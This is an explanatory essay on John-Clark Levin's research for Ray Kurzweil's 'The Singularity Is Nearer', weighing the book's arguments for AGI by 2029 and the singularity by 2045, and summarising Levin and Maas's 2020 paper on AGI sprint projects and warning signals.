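# John-Clark Levin's research for Ray Kurzweil's "The Singularity Is Nearer" and his own writing on AGI timelines

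## What is known of Levin's part in the book

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) for more than sixty years. He invented systems for text and speech recognition and musical synthesis, but most people know him for his forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that people will merge with it around 2045, an event he calls the singularity. The book is a sequel to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which popularised the term, according to Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024).

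John-Clark Levin is head of research at Kurzweil Technologies, which Kurzweil founded in 1995. In early 2026 Levin was also completing a doctorate on AI foresight, the study of how the technology may develop, according to *Superintelligent AI*, a notice from St John's College, Cambridge, for an online talk. Kurzweil thanks him in the book for research and data analysis, and two of Levin's professional biographies mention it. The published evidence on whether the two dates are partly his work is only a few sentences long, and most of it probably comes from the two men themselves.

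### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans across all cognitive domains. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use the term in this sense, for broad and flexible systems that reach at least human level in every domain. (Matthijs Maas, Levin's co-author, was then at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty.)

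Kurzweil's own definition is close to theirs, but he specifies an educated human. He defines AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task such a person can. In June 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, took a recent interview to mean that Kurzweil had postponed his prediction for AGI to perhaps 2032. Kurzweil emailed him a correction, which Marcus (2024) printed in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*. In it, Kurzweil keeps the same definition and still expects AGI by 2029. The remark that misled Marcus was about poetry. Kurzweil thinks that writing as well as the best human poets is a higher bar than AGI, and that AI might take longer to reach it.

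The book's marker for 2029 is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges question an AI and some humans by text, without seeing them, and the AI passes if the judges cannot tell which one it is after a set time. Turing left the detailed rules open. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they made much harder than other versions. Kurzweil takes a valid pass as proof that a machine has mastered language and common-sense reasoning. He also expects that such a machine would have to hide some of its abilities, since solving any mathematics problem instantly would give it away. He therefore expects that AI able to pass the test will already be far better than the best humans in most fields.

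Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. Levin and Maas give two reasons for expecting AGI to be close to superintelligence. A human-level AI would keep the advantages computers already have, so a system that could read English at a high-school level could memorise all of Wikipedia. It might also improve its own design, and the improved version might do the same, a process some researchers call an intelligence explosion.

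The singularity, in Kurzweil's sense, happens to people as well as to machines. He takes the word from mathematics, where it means an undefined point in a function (as in division by zero), and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. He stresses that he is using it as a metaphor. He expects change to become too fast for people to comprehend with their present intelligence, but not infinitely fast. In the 2030s, he expects, people will begin to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of a person's mind would at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 people would have extended their minds many millions of times. Somebody could therefore expect superintelligence well before 2045 and still think the singularity unlikely, for instance because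 they doubt that anyone will connect brains to computers on this scale.

### Kurzweil's thanks

Levin is the first person outside the family whom Kurzweil thanks in the acknowledgments, ahead of his editor, his literary agent and Aaron Kleiner, his business partner since 1973. Kurzweil thanks him for "meticulous research and intelligent analysis of the data that serves as a basic foundation ...".

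By "the foundation", Kurzweil may mean the data that Levin researched and analysed, or Levin's analysis itself, which would be a larger compliment. The singular verb fits both readings. Either way, he is thanking Levin for work on evidence. He does not mention forecasting or writing in thanking Levin, and he credits Nanda Barker-Hook for the writing.

The book's main text ends before page 293, an appendix fills the next twenty pages, and the endnotes run from page 313 to page 400. Somebody had to find, check and update the evidence in all of this, and Levin, who is thanked for data analysis, is an obvious candidate for a good part of that work. But Kurzweil separately thanks Sarah Black for "outstanding research insights and organization of ideas", and Laksman Frank for graphic design and illustrations. Even where Levin supplied the figures for a chart, Frank may well have drawn it, and Black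 may have had a say in where it went.

Kurzweil names Levin again in a list of sixteen members of "the Kurzweil team" who gave significant research, writing and logistical support. The list also includes Black, Frank, Barker-Hook and Kleiner. Kurzweil does not say who did which kind of work, so the list adds little beyond the fact that research for the book was a group effort.

Kurzweil's adjectives probably tell us little about how much Levin contributed, because he praises everyone in the acknowledgments. He credits his publicists with "exceptional" expertise and his editor with "unwavering" leadership, for example. What he thanks each person for is more useful, because it varies with the person's job. Levin is the only individual he thanks for analysing data, and he is thanked near the top. Levin's contribution was therefore likely substantial, though this evidence doesn't show which parts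 of the book it went into.

### Levin's biographical notes

The other evidence is a handful of short biographies on the websites of organisations for which Levin has worked, spoken or written. People normally supply such biographies themselves, so these are best read as Levin's own description of his job, and their agreement does not independently confirm it.

The oldest source that can be roughly dated is *John-Clark Levin*, from Singularity University, a business-education organisation that Kurzweil co-founded. It was written within a year or so of the book's release, since it mentions the book becoming a bestseller "last summer". It gives Levin's title as research lead and his subject as the roadmap to artificial superintelligence, with some attention to uses in the life sciences.

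Yorktown Institute's *John-Clark Levin*, from the US policy institute where he is a fellow, is newer and more detailed. It describes him as head of research, leading "foresight and metrology about timelines and roadmaps to AGI". Metrology is the science of measurement, so the phrase presumably covers ways of measuring AI progress as well as predicting when AGI will arrive. He also studies how to keep broadly superhuman systems safe and under human control, and follows new uses of AI in biomedicine, materials science and humanoid robotics. The Free Press' *John-Clark Levin*, an author's note from an online news outlet, is much shorter. It also calls him head of research, gives his subject as foresight about superintelligent AI and its implications for humanity, and does not mention the book.

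Levin's change of title from research lead to head of research may not have been a promotion. St John's College, Cambridge, still called him Research Lead in its notice for a talk in March 2026, so the two titles seem to be used loosely for the same post.

Two of the notes, from Singularity University and Yorktown Institute, include a description of Levin's research followed by an almost identical statement that "this work was featured" in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In the Singularity University note, "this work" refers to the roadmap to superintelligence and its applications in the life sciences. In the newer Yorktown note, it refers to a longer list that includes AGI timelines, human control and humanoid robots. The most likely explanation is that Levin, or whoever edits his biography, kept the sentence and updated the job description before it. If so, the newer note is not evidence that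 his research on controlling AI went into the book. That research might have contributed to the chapter called "Peril", and the chapter on health would suit his interest in life sciences, but neither Kurzweil nor Levin has linked Levin to those chapters.

"Featured" is also vague. It could mean that Kurzweil built a chapter on Levin's research or only that he used some of Levin's figures in the notes. It is consistent with the acknowledgments, which also indicate that Kurzweil used Levin's research. Neither the biographies nor the acknowledgments credit Levin with a particular chart, chapter or forecast.

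These notes all put AGI, superintelligence or superhuman AI at the centre of Levin's work, and none gives the singularity as something he studies. The closest is the Yorktown note, which lists him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company. The omission is weak evidence, since short biographies leave out a lot. Still, researching AGI timelines for Kurzweil does not mean that Levin shares Kurzweil's view of 2045.

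### When he started

No public source seems to give the date when Levin began working for Kurzweil. He must have done his research before the book came out in mid-2024, but the earliest he could have started is much harder to determine. Levin and Maas list only university affiliations on the title page of their 2020 paper, and Levin's is Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies. He may not yet have joined Kurzweil Technologies, or he may have left it off, as academics often do with part-time jobs.

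Kurzweil recalls that while he was writing early drafts, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus put human-level AI somewhere between the 2040s and the 2050s, and that by May 2022 it had moved to 2029. So he was working on the book before May 2022, at least two years before it was published. This doesn't establish when Levin became involved, which could have been at any point from the first draft to the last revisions.

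Neither man appears to have given an interview describing how they worked together. The subject may have come up at the Cambridge event, which St John's College advertised as a live online conversation between Levin and Jess Gorman, a fellow alumnus, about the path to superhuman AI, its dangers and its benefits. The college said Levin would draw on his research and share predictions. No recording seems to be public.

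### Whether the dates could be his

It is much clearer that Kurzweil first proposed the dates 2029 and 2045. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029. He repeated that prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which also put the singularity around 2045.

Levin took up the subject too late to have originated either the 2029 or the 2045 date. According to the note from Yorktown Institute, he has studied AI "for the past 16 years", at Claremont, Harvard and Cambridge. The same note gives 2025 as the end of Kurzweil's time as Google's chief futurist, so its present version dates from 2025 or later, and Levin began in 2009 at the earliest and more likely about 2010. Singularity University gives the period as "the past decade", which would mean a start around 2014 or 2015. The two figures need not conflict, since the shorter one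 covers only Harvard and Cambridge. Even if Levin began at the earlier date, 2029 had already been in print for about ten years and 2045 for about four or five.

Levin could have had some influence on Kurzweil's decision to keep the forecasts. As the person analysing the data, he was well placed to notice if it pointed to a later year and to tell Kurzweil. Perhaps he checked and the numbers held up, or perhaps Kurzweil, who had defended 2029 for a quarter of a century, never considered changing it. There is no public evidence either way. Kurzweil treats the forecasts as his alone. He is the book's only named author and holds the copyright, he writes of "my 2029 prediction", and when Marcus thought the date had slipped, Kurzweil himself wrote to say he had not revised it.

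A head of research can gather and test the evidence for his employer's forecast without agreeing with it, so Levin's name in the acknowledgments does not show that he agrees with Kurzweil's dates of 2029 or 2045. Evidence of his views on timing has to come from his own publications, chiefly the paper with Maas.

Levin could therefore have made a difference only to the evidence for the dates. Much of it is newer than the dates. The new book extends Kurzweil's record of computing costs to 2023 and compares his forecast with a Metaculus consensus from 2022, neither of which he could have done in 2005. Somebody on his team had to assemble this material, and Levin, whom he thanks for analysing the data, very probably did some of it. This is an inference from Levin's job and one sentence of thanks, and it does not show that he worked on any particular figure.

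## How the book argues for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's argument for both dates starts with the falling cost of computing. He argues that cheap computing made neural networks work and that AI will close its remaining gaps with humans by 2029. He then expects superhuman AI to help engineers connect brains to computers in the 2030s, and those connections to multiply human intelligence millions of times by 2045. A reader could accept the steps up to 2029 and reject the later ones. The two forecasts also have different tests, and Kurzweil has defined the 2029 test far more exactly.

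### What has to happen by 2029

In 2002 Kapor predicted that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The stake is $20,000, according to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges question four candidates by text: the computer and three humans they do not know. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The candidates may invent their life histories. The judges may not use machine intelligence, which would rule out AI detectors.

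The computer must then convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three humans. Even a computer that nobody could tell from a human would fail fairly often by chance. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

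Kurzweil has so far held himself to this standard. In 2014, when people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he posted a transcript, judged the program lacking and did not claim the money.

In recent interviews, Kurzweil has put more weight on AGI and raised the bar for it. In 2024, when he corrected Marcus, he defined AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. In a 2025 interview, he defined it as AI that can match the experts in every field at once, a standard no human meets (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025). His definition on the Moonshots podcast in early 2026 similarly required expertise across thousands of fields, according to the summary in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*.

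The bet also tests for something different from AGI. Kapor's judges will be looking for signs of a machine, so a computer could pass while knowing no more than an ordinary adult. An AI with expert knowledge of everything could fail because its personality drifted over two hours, and Kurzweil told TWiT that AI had not quite managed a consistent personality. Yet in the same interview he called AGI and the Turing test "the same prediction". That is true only if both abilities arrive at about the same time. If they don't, the result of the bet in 2029 might not show whether he was right about AGI.

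He also expects about five years of disputed claims before everyone accepts that AI has passed. General agreement is a much looser test than the bet, and it would be a pity if it replaced the bet.

### What has to happen by 2045

Kurzweil predicts that people will have merged with AI by 2045, the date he gives for the singularity. In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why the singularity should take until then if AI reaches human level in 2029. According to *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of transcripts on the website LifeArchitect, he answered that AI in the 2030s will do remarkable things that humans cannot, but that this will be like having more humans around. The singularity requires people to be able to do these things themselves. Looking something up on a computer takes five or ten seconds and feels like consulting somebody else, he said, whereas he expects the merged mind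 to produce the answer as if from memory. He also rejected the idea of a sudden take-off in which AI improves itself almost instantly, and expects exponential growth throughout.

Superhuman AI alone would therefore not fulfil the forecast. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He cannot have been using the word in Kurzweil's sense.

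It is less clear how much more intelligent people must become, because Kurzweil's figures vary. The book's figure is many millions of times, but he told an audience in Barcelona in March 2025 that it would be a million. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him predicting a billion. TeamDay reports that in early 2026 he said the next ten years would bring "my definition of singularity", with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. That would put the singularity in the mid-2030s, although he was still giving 2045 as the date. He may have been speaking loosely, since the book also describes a thousandfold increase in the 2030s as an earlier stage. Nobody has a unit for measuring these multiples, and there is no equivalent of the Kapor rules for deciding whether the singularity has happened.

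Critics accuse Kurzweil of grading his own predictions generously. He told TWiT that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct to within a year. Some independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses his prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. The prediction can be counted as correct if it means that phones, tablets and cars would take over many of computers' functions, but many such devices were already popular in 2005. The rules of the bet protect the 2029 forecast from this kind of reading, but nothing similar protects the 2045 forecast.

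### Cheaper computing

Kurzweil began tracking the cost of computing in the 1980s to decide when to release his inventions. His chart in the book shows price-performance, the computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, from 1939 to 2023. The trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. It continues across electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that engineers keep fitting more transistors on a chip, applies only to integrated circuits.

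He explains the trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. The mechanism is plausible, but it does not determine the rate, which comes from the data.

According to Kurzweil, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as it did in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months, which is the rate he states. He gives two other multiples in the book and a fourth in the TWiT interview, and the same calculation works for all of them.

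| Period | Increase in computing per dollar | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 to 2025 | 75 quadrillion times | 18 months |
| 1959 to 2023 | 1.6 trillion times | 19 months |
| 1969 to 2016 | 2.8 billion times | 18 months |
| 2005 to 2023 | 11,200 times | 16 months |

The figures fit together well. The latest period is slightly faster, but the chart plots the best machine available at each date, and a two-month difference could easily come from which machines are first and last. All four multiples come from Kurzweil (and presumably from the data Levin analysed), so their agreement supports the arithmetic but not the underlying prices.

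The obvious objection is that exponential growth must eventually stop. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's earlier book, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) noted that transistors would have to be smaller than atoms within about 15 years if the trend continued, and that the industry's plans covered perhaps another hundredfold increase. Kurzweil's answer was that a new kind of hardware would replace transistors, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

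Kurzweil has been closer to right in this exchange so far, since the increase was 11,200-fold. But it did not come from the new technology he expected to take over. The latest machine on his chart is an Nvidia chip, which is still an integrated circuit. Engineers got much more out of integrated circuits than critics of the technology expected, and it is unknown whether a successor will be ready when those gains run out. This hardly matters for the 2029 forecast, which needs only four or five more doublings after 2023, at 16 months per doubling. The 2045 forecast needs more than sixteen, an increase of about 90,000 times.

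### Why neural networks began to work

Kurzweil then turns to early AI research, which had two main approaches. In the symbolic approach, programmers wrote down rules that a human expert might use. But these rules interacted. Ten rules can combine in 1,023 ways and a hundred rules in more than 10³⁰, so past some point each new rule was likely to cause more errors than it fixed.

In the connectionist approach, programmers build a network of simple units and let it learn from examples. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and fires if the total is high enough. Training adjusts the weights until the network usually gives the right answer. Kurzweil saw an early version in 1964, when he visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell. Rosenblatt's Perceptron had one layer of units and could recognise printed letters, but it struggled when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt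 told Kurzweil that more layers would solve the problem, but died in 1971 without testing the idea. By then, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a proof of what one-layer networks could not do, which drove away most of the field's funding.

Researchers later adopted networks with many layers, but Kurzweil says these were impractical until the mid-2010s, when computing became cheap enough. Price-performance had risen 2.8 billion-fold since Minsky and Papert's book. On this account, the ideas existed before hardware made them practical, which would also explain why breakthroughs have seemed so sudden. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio estimated that AI able to describe an image's content was at least two decades away, but Google presented such a system the next month.

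Kurzweil accepts that cheap computing was only part of why AI improved. When the host of *Intelligent Machines* asked whether computing was the sole reason, he replied that it was "a necessary capability" and that software had improved as well. That seems right, since multi-layer networks also needed far more training data, and somebody had to work out how to design and train them. His answer is enough for his historical claim, but it makes the forecast harder, because he has no long, smooth curve for new ideas as he does for the price of computing.

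Kurzweil's earlier argument for 2029 illustrates the problem. In the 2005 book, according to a review on Fourmilab, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain by about 2020. Scientists would then reverse-engineer the brain, and a machine would pass the Turing test around 2030. Kurzweil kept the date even though language models advanced without anyone copying a brain in detail. He could fairly answer that cheap computing mattered more than the method, and that he got this right. But the decade he had allowed for reverse-engineering the brain can no longer be the reason for choosing 2029.

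### Whether AI closes the remaining gaps in time

Kurzweil's case for the last few years before 2029 rests mostly on what AI has already done. He had expected AI to master a wide range of intellectual tasks by 2020 if it was going to pass the Turing test by 2029, and he points to its successes in *Jeopardy!*, Go, radiology and drug discovery. He adds that people tend to think less of an achievement once a machine has managed it, which makes progress look smaller than it is.

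A list of successes cannot show how hard the remaining tasks are. Quiggin (2012) makes an argument about this in *Singularity review repost*, an earlier reprint of the same review. He was writing about the economics of computing, but I think the argument deserves more attention than his point about transistors.

In weather forecasting, steady improvements need exponentially more computing. If most problems eventually become like this, AI would make fast progress on the easy parts and then slow to a linear pace, even while computing kept getting exponentially cheaper.

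Kurzweil's closest reply is that software multiplies the gains from hardware, sometimes by a factor of millions. Linear progress might also be enough if the remaining gaps are small. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) now finds it somewhat more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected than that superintelligent agents will take over the economy. He adds that nobody can tell for sure. An AI that uneven would fail Kurzweil's test, which requires expert ability in every field.

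The book's outside evidence consists of other people's forecasts. A 2018 survey of AI experts gave an aggregate date of around 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. The Metaculus consensus moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and later went as early as 2026. Kurzweil also often recalls a Stanford conference in 2000 where several hundred experts discussed his prediction. By his account, about 80% agreed that AGI would come, but the consensus was that it would take a hundred years.

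Opinion clearly moved towards Kurzweil, which counts for something, because he had held his position when it was unpopular. It is weaker evidence that he is right. The survey and Metaculus asked different groups of people, so the drop from 2060 to 2029 is not a change of mind by one group. The forecasters were also reacting to the same language models that Kurzweil cites, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from the models themselves. And a consensus that moved by more than a decade within two years could move again. (On the bet itself, forecasters answering a Metaculus question by Barnett (2020) have put the chance that an AI passes in time at 85%.)

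In 1999, the falling cost of computing was a sound reason to expect human-level AI much sooner than most experts did, but it is a weak argument for 2029 in particular. Kurzweil does not know how much computing AGI requires, so he cannot use his curve to choose 2029 over 2027 or 2035. Progress in AI systems since the book came out, rather than the curve, has made a date close to 2029 look far more likely.

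### Connecting brains to computers

Kurzweil's 2045 prediction depends on superhuman AI solving a problem in biology. He expects it to help engineers add layers of virtual neurons, running in the cloud, to the human neocortex. Part of the appeal is speed, since neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital hardware at several billion. In the October 2024 interview, he pointed to Neuralink, whose implants had by then let two paralysed patients control a computer by thought. He expects nanorobots to do far more in the 2030s, and he told TWiT that merging with AI would not require surgery.

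The gap between these devices and the forecast is very large. A device that moves a cursor has to pick up what a patient intends to do, but one that extends abstract thought would have to read ideas and write new ones into the brain in a form that the person experiences as their own. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* makes the basic objection that the singularity would need a far better understanding of intelligence and of how humans could merge with technology. Daniel S. Smith reports in a Times of Israel blog that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter considered the idea of the singularity over-promising and that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called it obscene and anti-human. Weizenbaum's complaint is moral, though, and would not stop anyone from building the technology.

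Kurzweil would reply that superhuman AI can supply the missing understanding. In Barcelona he predicted that AI would simulate biology and test billions of molecular sequences, so that researchers could find treatments much faster. The 2045 argument depends mainly on whether a lack of intelligence is what holds neuroscience back. If it is, an AI better than every neuroscientist could plausibly do decades of work in a few years. Such an AI would help much less if the main obstacle is slow experiments on living people. Simulating a molecule is also far easier than showing that a device can stay in a healthy person's brain for years without harming them.

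Quiggin's review gives some reason to expect the slower outcome. He pointed out in 2005 that progress outside computing had been sluggish, with Americans spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier. He also noted that nanotechnology in the strict sense of atomic-level engineering, on which Kurzweil's nanorobots depend, had produced almost nothing. The effect of cheaper computing on the rest of the economy, in his account, depends on demand. If demand for computing grows faster than its price falls, computing takes a rising share of the economy and more industries start to improve at its pace. If demand grows more slowly, computing becomes almost free and everything else carries on much as before. Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out the first outcome.

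The economic record up to 2024 looks more like business as usual. US growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, and exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, for ordinary reasons such as the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledges a "productivity puzzle" in the new book. AI had not reached human level in those years, so the record doesn't refute his claim about what superhuman AI would do, but it does show that computing can become thousands of times cheaper without the rest of the economy growing at a similar rate.

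### From thousands to millions

If the links work, going from the thousandfold gain Kurzweil expects at first to the millionfold gain he expects by 2045 would take about ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at 16 months each. The links would therefore have to be in use by about 2032 for cheaper computing alone to achieve this by 2045. If they arrived in the late 2030s, better software or much higher spending would have to make up the difference.

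More capacity might not mean proportionally more intelligence. Kurzweil defines intelligence as using limited resources to solve problems, and solving harder problems or solving them faster counts as more intelligent. On problems like weather forecasting, where steady gains need exponentially more computing, a mind with a million times the capacity might be only modestly better.

According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil reached the 2045 date in 2005 largely by extrapolating hardware trends and combining them with a guess at how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. He did not base it on an estimate of how long brain-computer links will take to develop. His method could give a rough date for abundant machine intelligence, but not for a merger with human brains, which depends on neuroscience, medicine and whether healthy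 people want the procedure. The case for 2045 is much weaker than the case for 2029, and would remain so even if AGI arrived on schedule.

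## What Levin has written about when AGI might arrive

Levin does not appear to have given a date for AGI in anything he has published or said under his own name. He comes closest in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, which he and Maas wrote for a 2020 workshop on evaluating progress in AI, while Levin was at Cambridge. They asked how anyone could tell that AGI had become achievable by something like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The paper does not distinguish Levin's views from Maas's.

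### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas argue that even if the US government had spent 4% or 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a working bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature. Nobody had yet divided the job into smaller problems such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, so the government would not have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had a clear roadmap. The Manhattan Project then took about three and a half years and cost about 0.4% of GDP at its peak.

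Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how far a problem can be divided into parts that many people can work on at once. More money speeds up progress when the surface area is large, but when it is small, progress depends on a few top thinkers making theoretical breakthroughs in sequence, and hiring thousands more researchers hardly helps. AI had almost no surface area before Turing's 1950 paper, because nobody had properly formulated the problem. Its surface area would be largest once scientists had answered every theoretical question and AGI only required somebody to build the hardware, supply the data or reassign enough existing computers. Levin and Maas did not claim to know where the field stood between these extremes in 2020.

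The runway is the period when the surface area is large enough that massive funding could produce AGI within several years. A state that tries to cross it quickly is running a sprint project. They expected such a project to shorten "a decade-plus trajectory" to between three and a half years (as with the Manhattan Project) and eight years (as with the Apollo moon programme).

Apollo's peak cost was also about 0.4% of GDP, which for the US in 2020 meant roughly $80 billion a year. Big scientific projects are much cheaper. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which they considered perhaps the most startling AI advance of the previous year, took an estimated $12 million of computing. They thought only a few of the richest states could afford a sprint, and that a government might run one by secretly funding private companies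 instead of moving scientists to a remote laboratory.

A government can also start too early. The US military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 trying to build what Levin and Maas regard as AGI, long before the science was ready. They expected that others might repeat the mistake, but thought the runway would be worth taking seriously even if nine out of ten sprints were premature.

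They worried mainly about how governments would react. As long as no amount of money can buy AGI, states lose little by cooperating on rules for AI. Once a government believes that a sprint to AGI would work, it will assume that its rivals can sprint too, and each side will have a reason to start first even if neither wants AGI for aggressive purposes. A few theoretical breakthroughs could create this situation quite suddenly. To anticipate it, a good warning sign is more useful than a forecast of the year AGI will arrive.

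### Three scenarios

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI research had most likely not yet reached the runway, since nobody had a plan for general intelligence that engineers could simply carry out. In their view, the rapid progress of the 2010s did not mean that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Researchers might first have to discover basic operations of human thought that nobody had yet described, or correct a deep misunderstanding of what intelligence is. Steady work over the coming decades might solve these problems.

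The field might instead have already been on the runway. The AI researcher Rich Sutton had argued in 2019 that methods that exploit more computing tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. If he was right, GPT-3 might have fallen short of human level mainly because it was too small. Developers could then reach AGI by adding far more computing, training data and parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), whether that took until "GPT-5 or GPT-12". Governments would either have missed the opportunity or secretly started a sprint.

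The remaining scenario has no runway. Some hard-to-predict discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, suddenly makes AGI possible with existing technology. A state could not have achieved this earlier by spending money, because nobody would have known which discovery to fund.

Their case against this last scenario is the weakest part of the paper. They point out that the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory all needed large-scale engineering, and they see no reason to expect AGI to be different. But these were all large engineering projects from the start, and the list leaves out breakthroughs like the transistor, which a small team at Bell Labs invented in 1947. Levin and Maas do accept that nobody could rule out a sudden discovery in advance.

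They had better reasons for thinking that the field was not yet on the runway, and most of these concerned how well-informed people were behaving:

- Almost none of the top laboratories or researchers described AGI as fully worked out in theory, and even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that scaling would go all the way.
- No AI lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets of more than $10 billion a year. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was $1 billion spread over several years.
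- There were no persistent rumours of a secret American or Chinese megaproject, which would have been hard to hide in such an open field.

This is decent evidence of what people with inside knowledge believed in 2020, but weaker evidence about the science. GPT-3 had only just come out, and even if scaling worked, investors could easily have needed a few years to be persuaded. Levin and Maas recognised that everyone might be overlooking the runway, but thought the simpler explanation was that the field had not reached it. They did not assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

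The ranking also depended on facts that could change, such as the funding of AI labs, which has since changed enormously. Quoting the ranking as Levin's current view would be a mistake.

### Six signals

Levin and Maas then proposed six kinds of evidence that the runway was getting closer:

- Defined sub-problems: researchers can list separate problems whose solutions would together produce AGI.
- A known relation of inputs to results: they can estimate how far performance improves with more computing, data or training time.
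- Dependence on capital: progress depends more on hardware and software, which money can buy, than on discoveries, which it can't reliably buy.
- Parallel approaches: several teams can try different ways around the same obstacle at once.
- Fast feedback: researchers can test an idea quickly, without lengthy training in the physical world, for example.
- Behaviour of key actors: a lab suddenly seeks and attracts far more money, or a government turns nationalistic about AI research or puts opaque funding into private companies.

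The behaviour of key actors is the only indirect signal on the list. It is useful because companies and governments keep much of what they know secret, but they can be wrong, as DARPA was. Investors might also invest heavily in a lab because they expect profits from ordinary products, and that funding would reveal little about AGI.

None of the six signals has a threshold, so two people could reasonably disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the sub-problems were defined well enough or how many signals had to be present. Levin and Maas admit that their criteria are vague, but reply that anyone who could make them fully concrete would already know how close the runway was. They wanted AGI theorists, managers of past megaprojects and policymakers to refine the list together. They also considered whether publishing such measures might help a state race to build AGI, and decided that it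 was better for everyone to ask the question openly than for governments to pursue it in private.

Yorktown Institute describes Levin's job as measuring timelines and roadmaps to AGI, which sounds a lot like this research programme. If he has developed the six signals further at Kurzweil Technologies, the results don't seem to be public.

### What the paper implies about dates

Levin and Maas come closest to giving a date in the paper's opening sentence, where they report that a large proportion of AI researchers expected AI to outperform humans at many or all tasks "within four or five decades", which would mean by 2060 or 2070. They cite two surveys for this, one of which is probably the 2018 survey that Kurzweil cites in the book. They do not say whether they agree with the researchers' estimate.

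They also don't discuss Kurzweil's forecasts. They cite his 2005 book once, as a source for the term "strong AI" in a list of names for roughly the same idea.

Their figures for a sprint do allow a rough check on whether the paper conflicts with 2029. A sprint of between three and a half and eight years that produced AGI by the end of 2029 would have to begin between the end of 2021 and the middle of 2026. Somebody could therefore agree that the field had not reached the runway in 2020 and still expect AGI by 2029. They could equally well expect it in 2050, because the paper contains no estimate of how long the missing basic research would take. (This calculation is only an illustration and does not appear in the paper.)

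Kurzweil and Levin differ more clearly in how they reason. Kurzweil argues mainly from the falling price of computing. In the scenario that Levin and Maas considered most likely, researchers are short of ideas, and cheaper computing would not bring AGI much closer until they found them. But if scaling is enough, the price of computing matters a great deal, and the two accounts largely agree. Levin may well have moved towards the scaling view as language models improved after 2020, but he does not seem to have published anything that shows whether he did.

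### A rate for computing progress

Levin's only public number about computing appears in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026). Ferguson suggests that AI's equivalent of Moore's law "might be" a doubling in the price-performance of computing hardware every 12 to 16 months. He thanks Levin, whose first name he misspells, "for this formulation".

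Levin is senior adviser for AI at Greenmantle, Ferguson's advisory firm, and in 2020 he and Maas thanked Ferguson for helpful conversations. Ferguson's attribution to Levin is therefore probably accurate, but it is second-hand, and Ferguson cites no data or publication for the range. It is also unclear whether "might" expresses doubt about the rate or about whether it is the right counterpart to Moore's law.

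The slower end of the range matches the 16-month rate in Kurzweil's book. The faster end makes little difference over a few years but an enormous one by 2045:

| Doubling time | Increase in computing per dollar, 2024 to 2029 | Increase, 2024 to 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | about 13 times | about 55,000 times |
| 12 months | 32 times | about 2 million times |

Over 21 years, or 252 months, there would be 15.75 doublings at the slower rate and 21 at the faster one. This calculation is an illustration that neither Levin nor Ferguson makes, and it assumes the rate stays constant.

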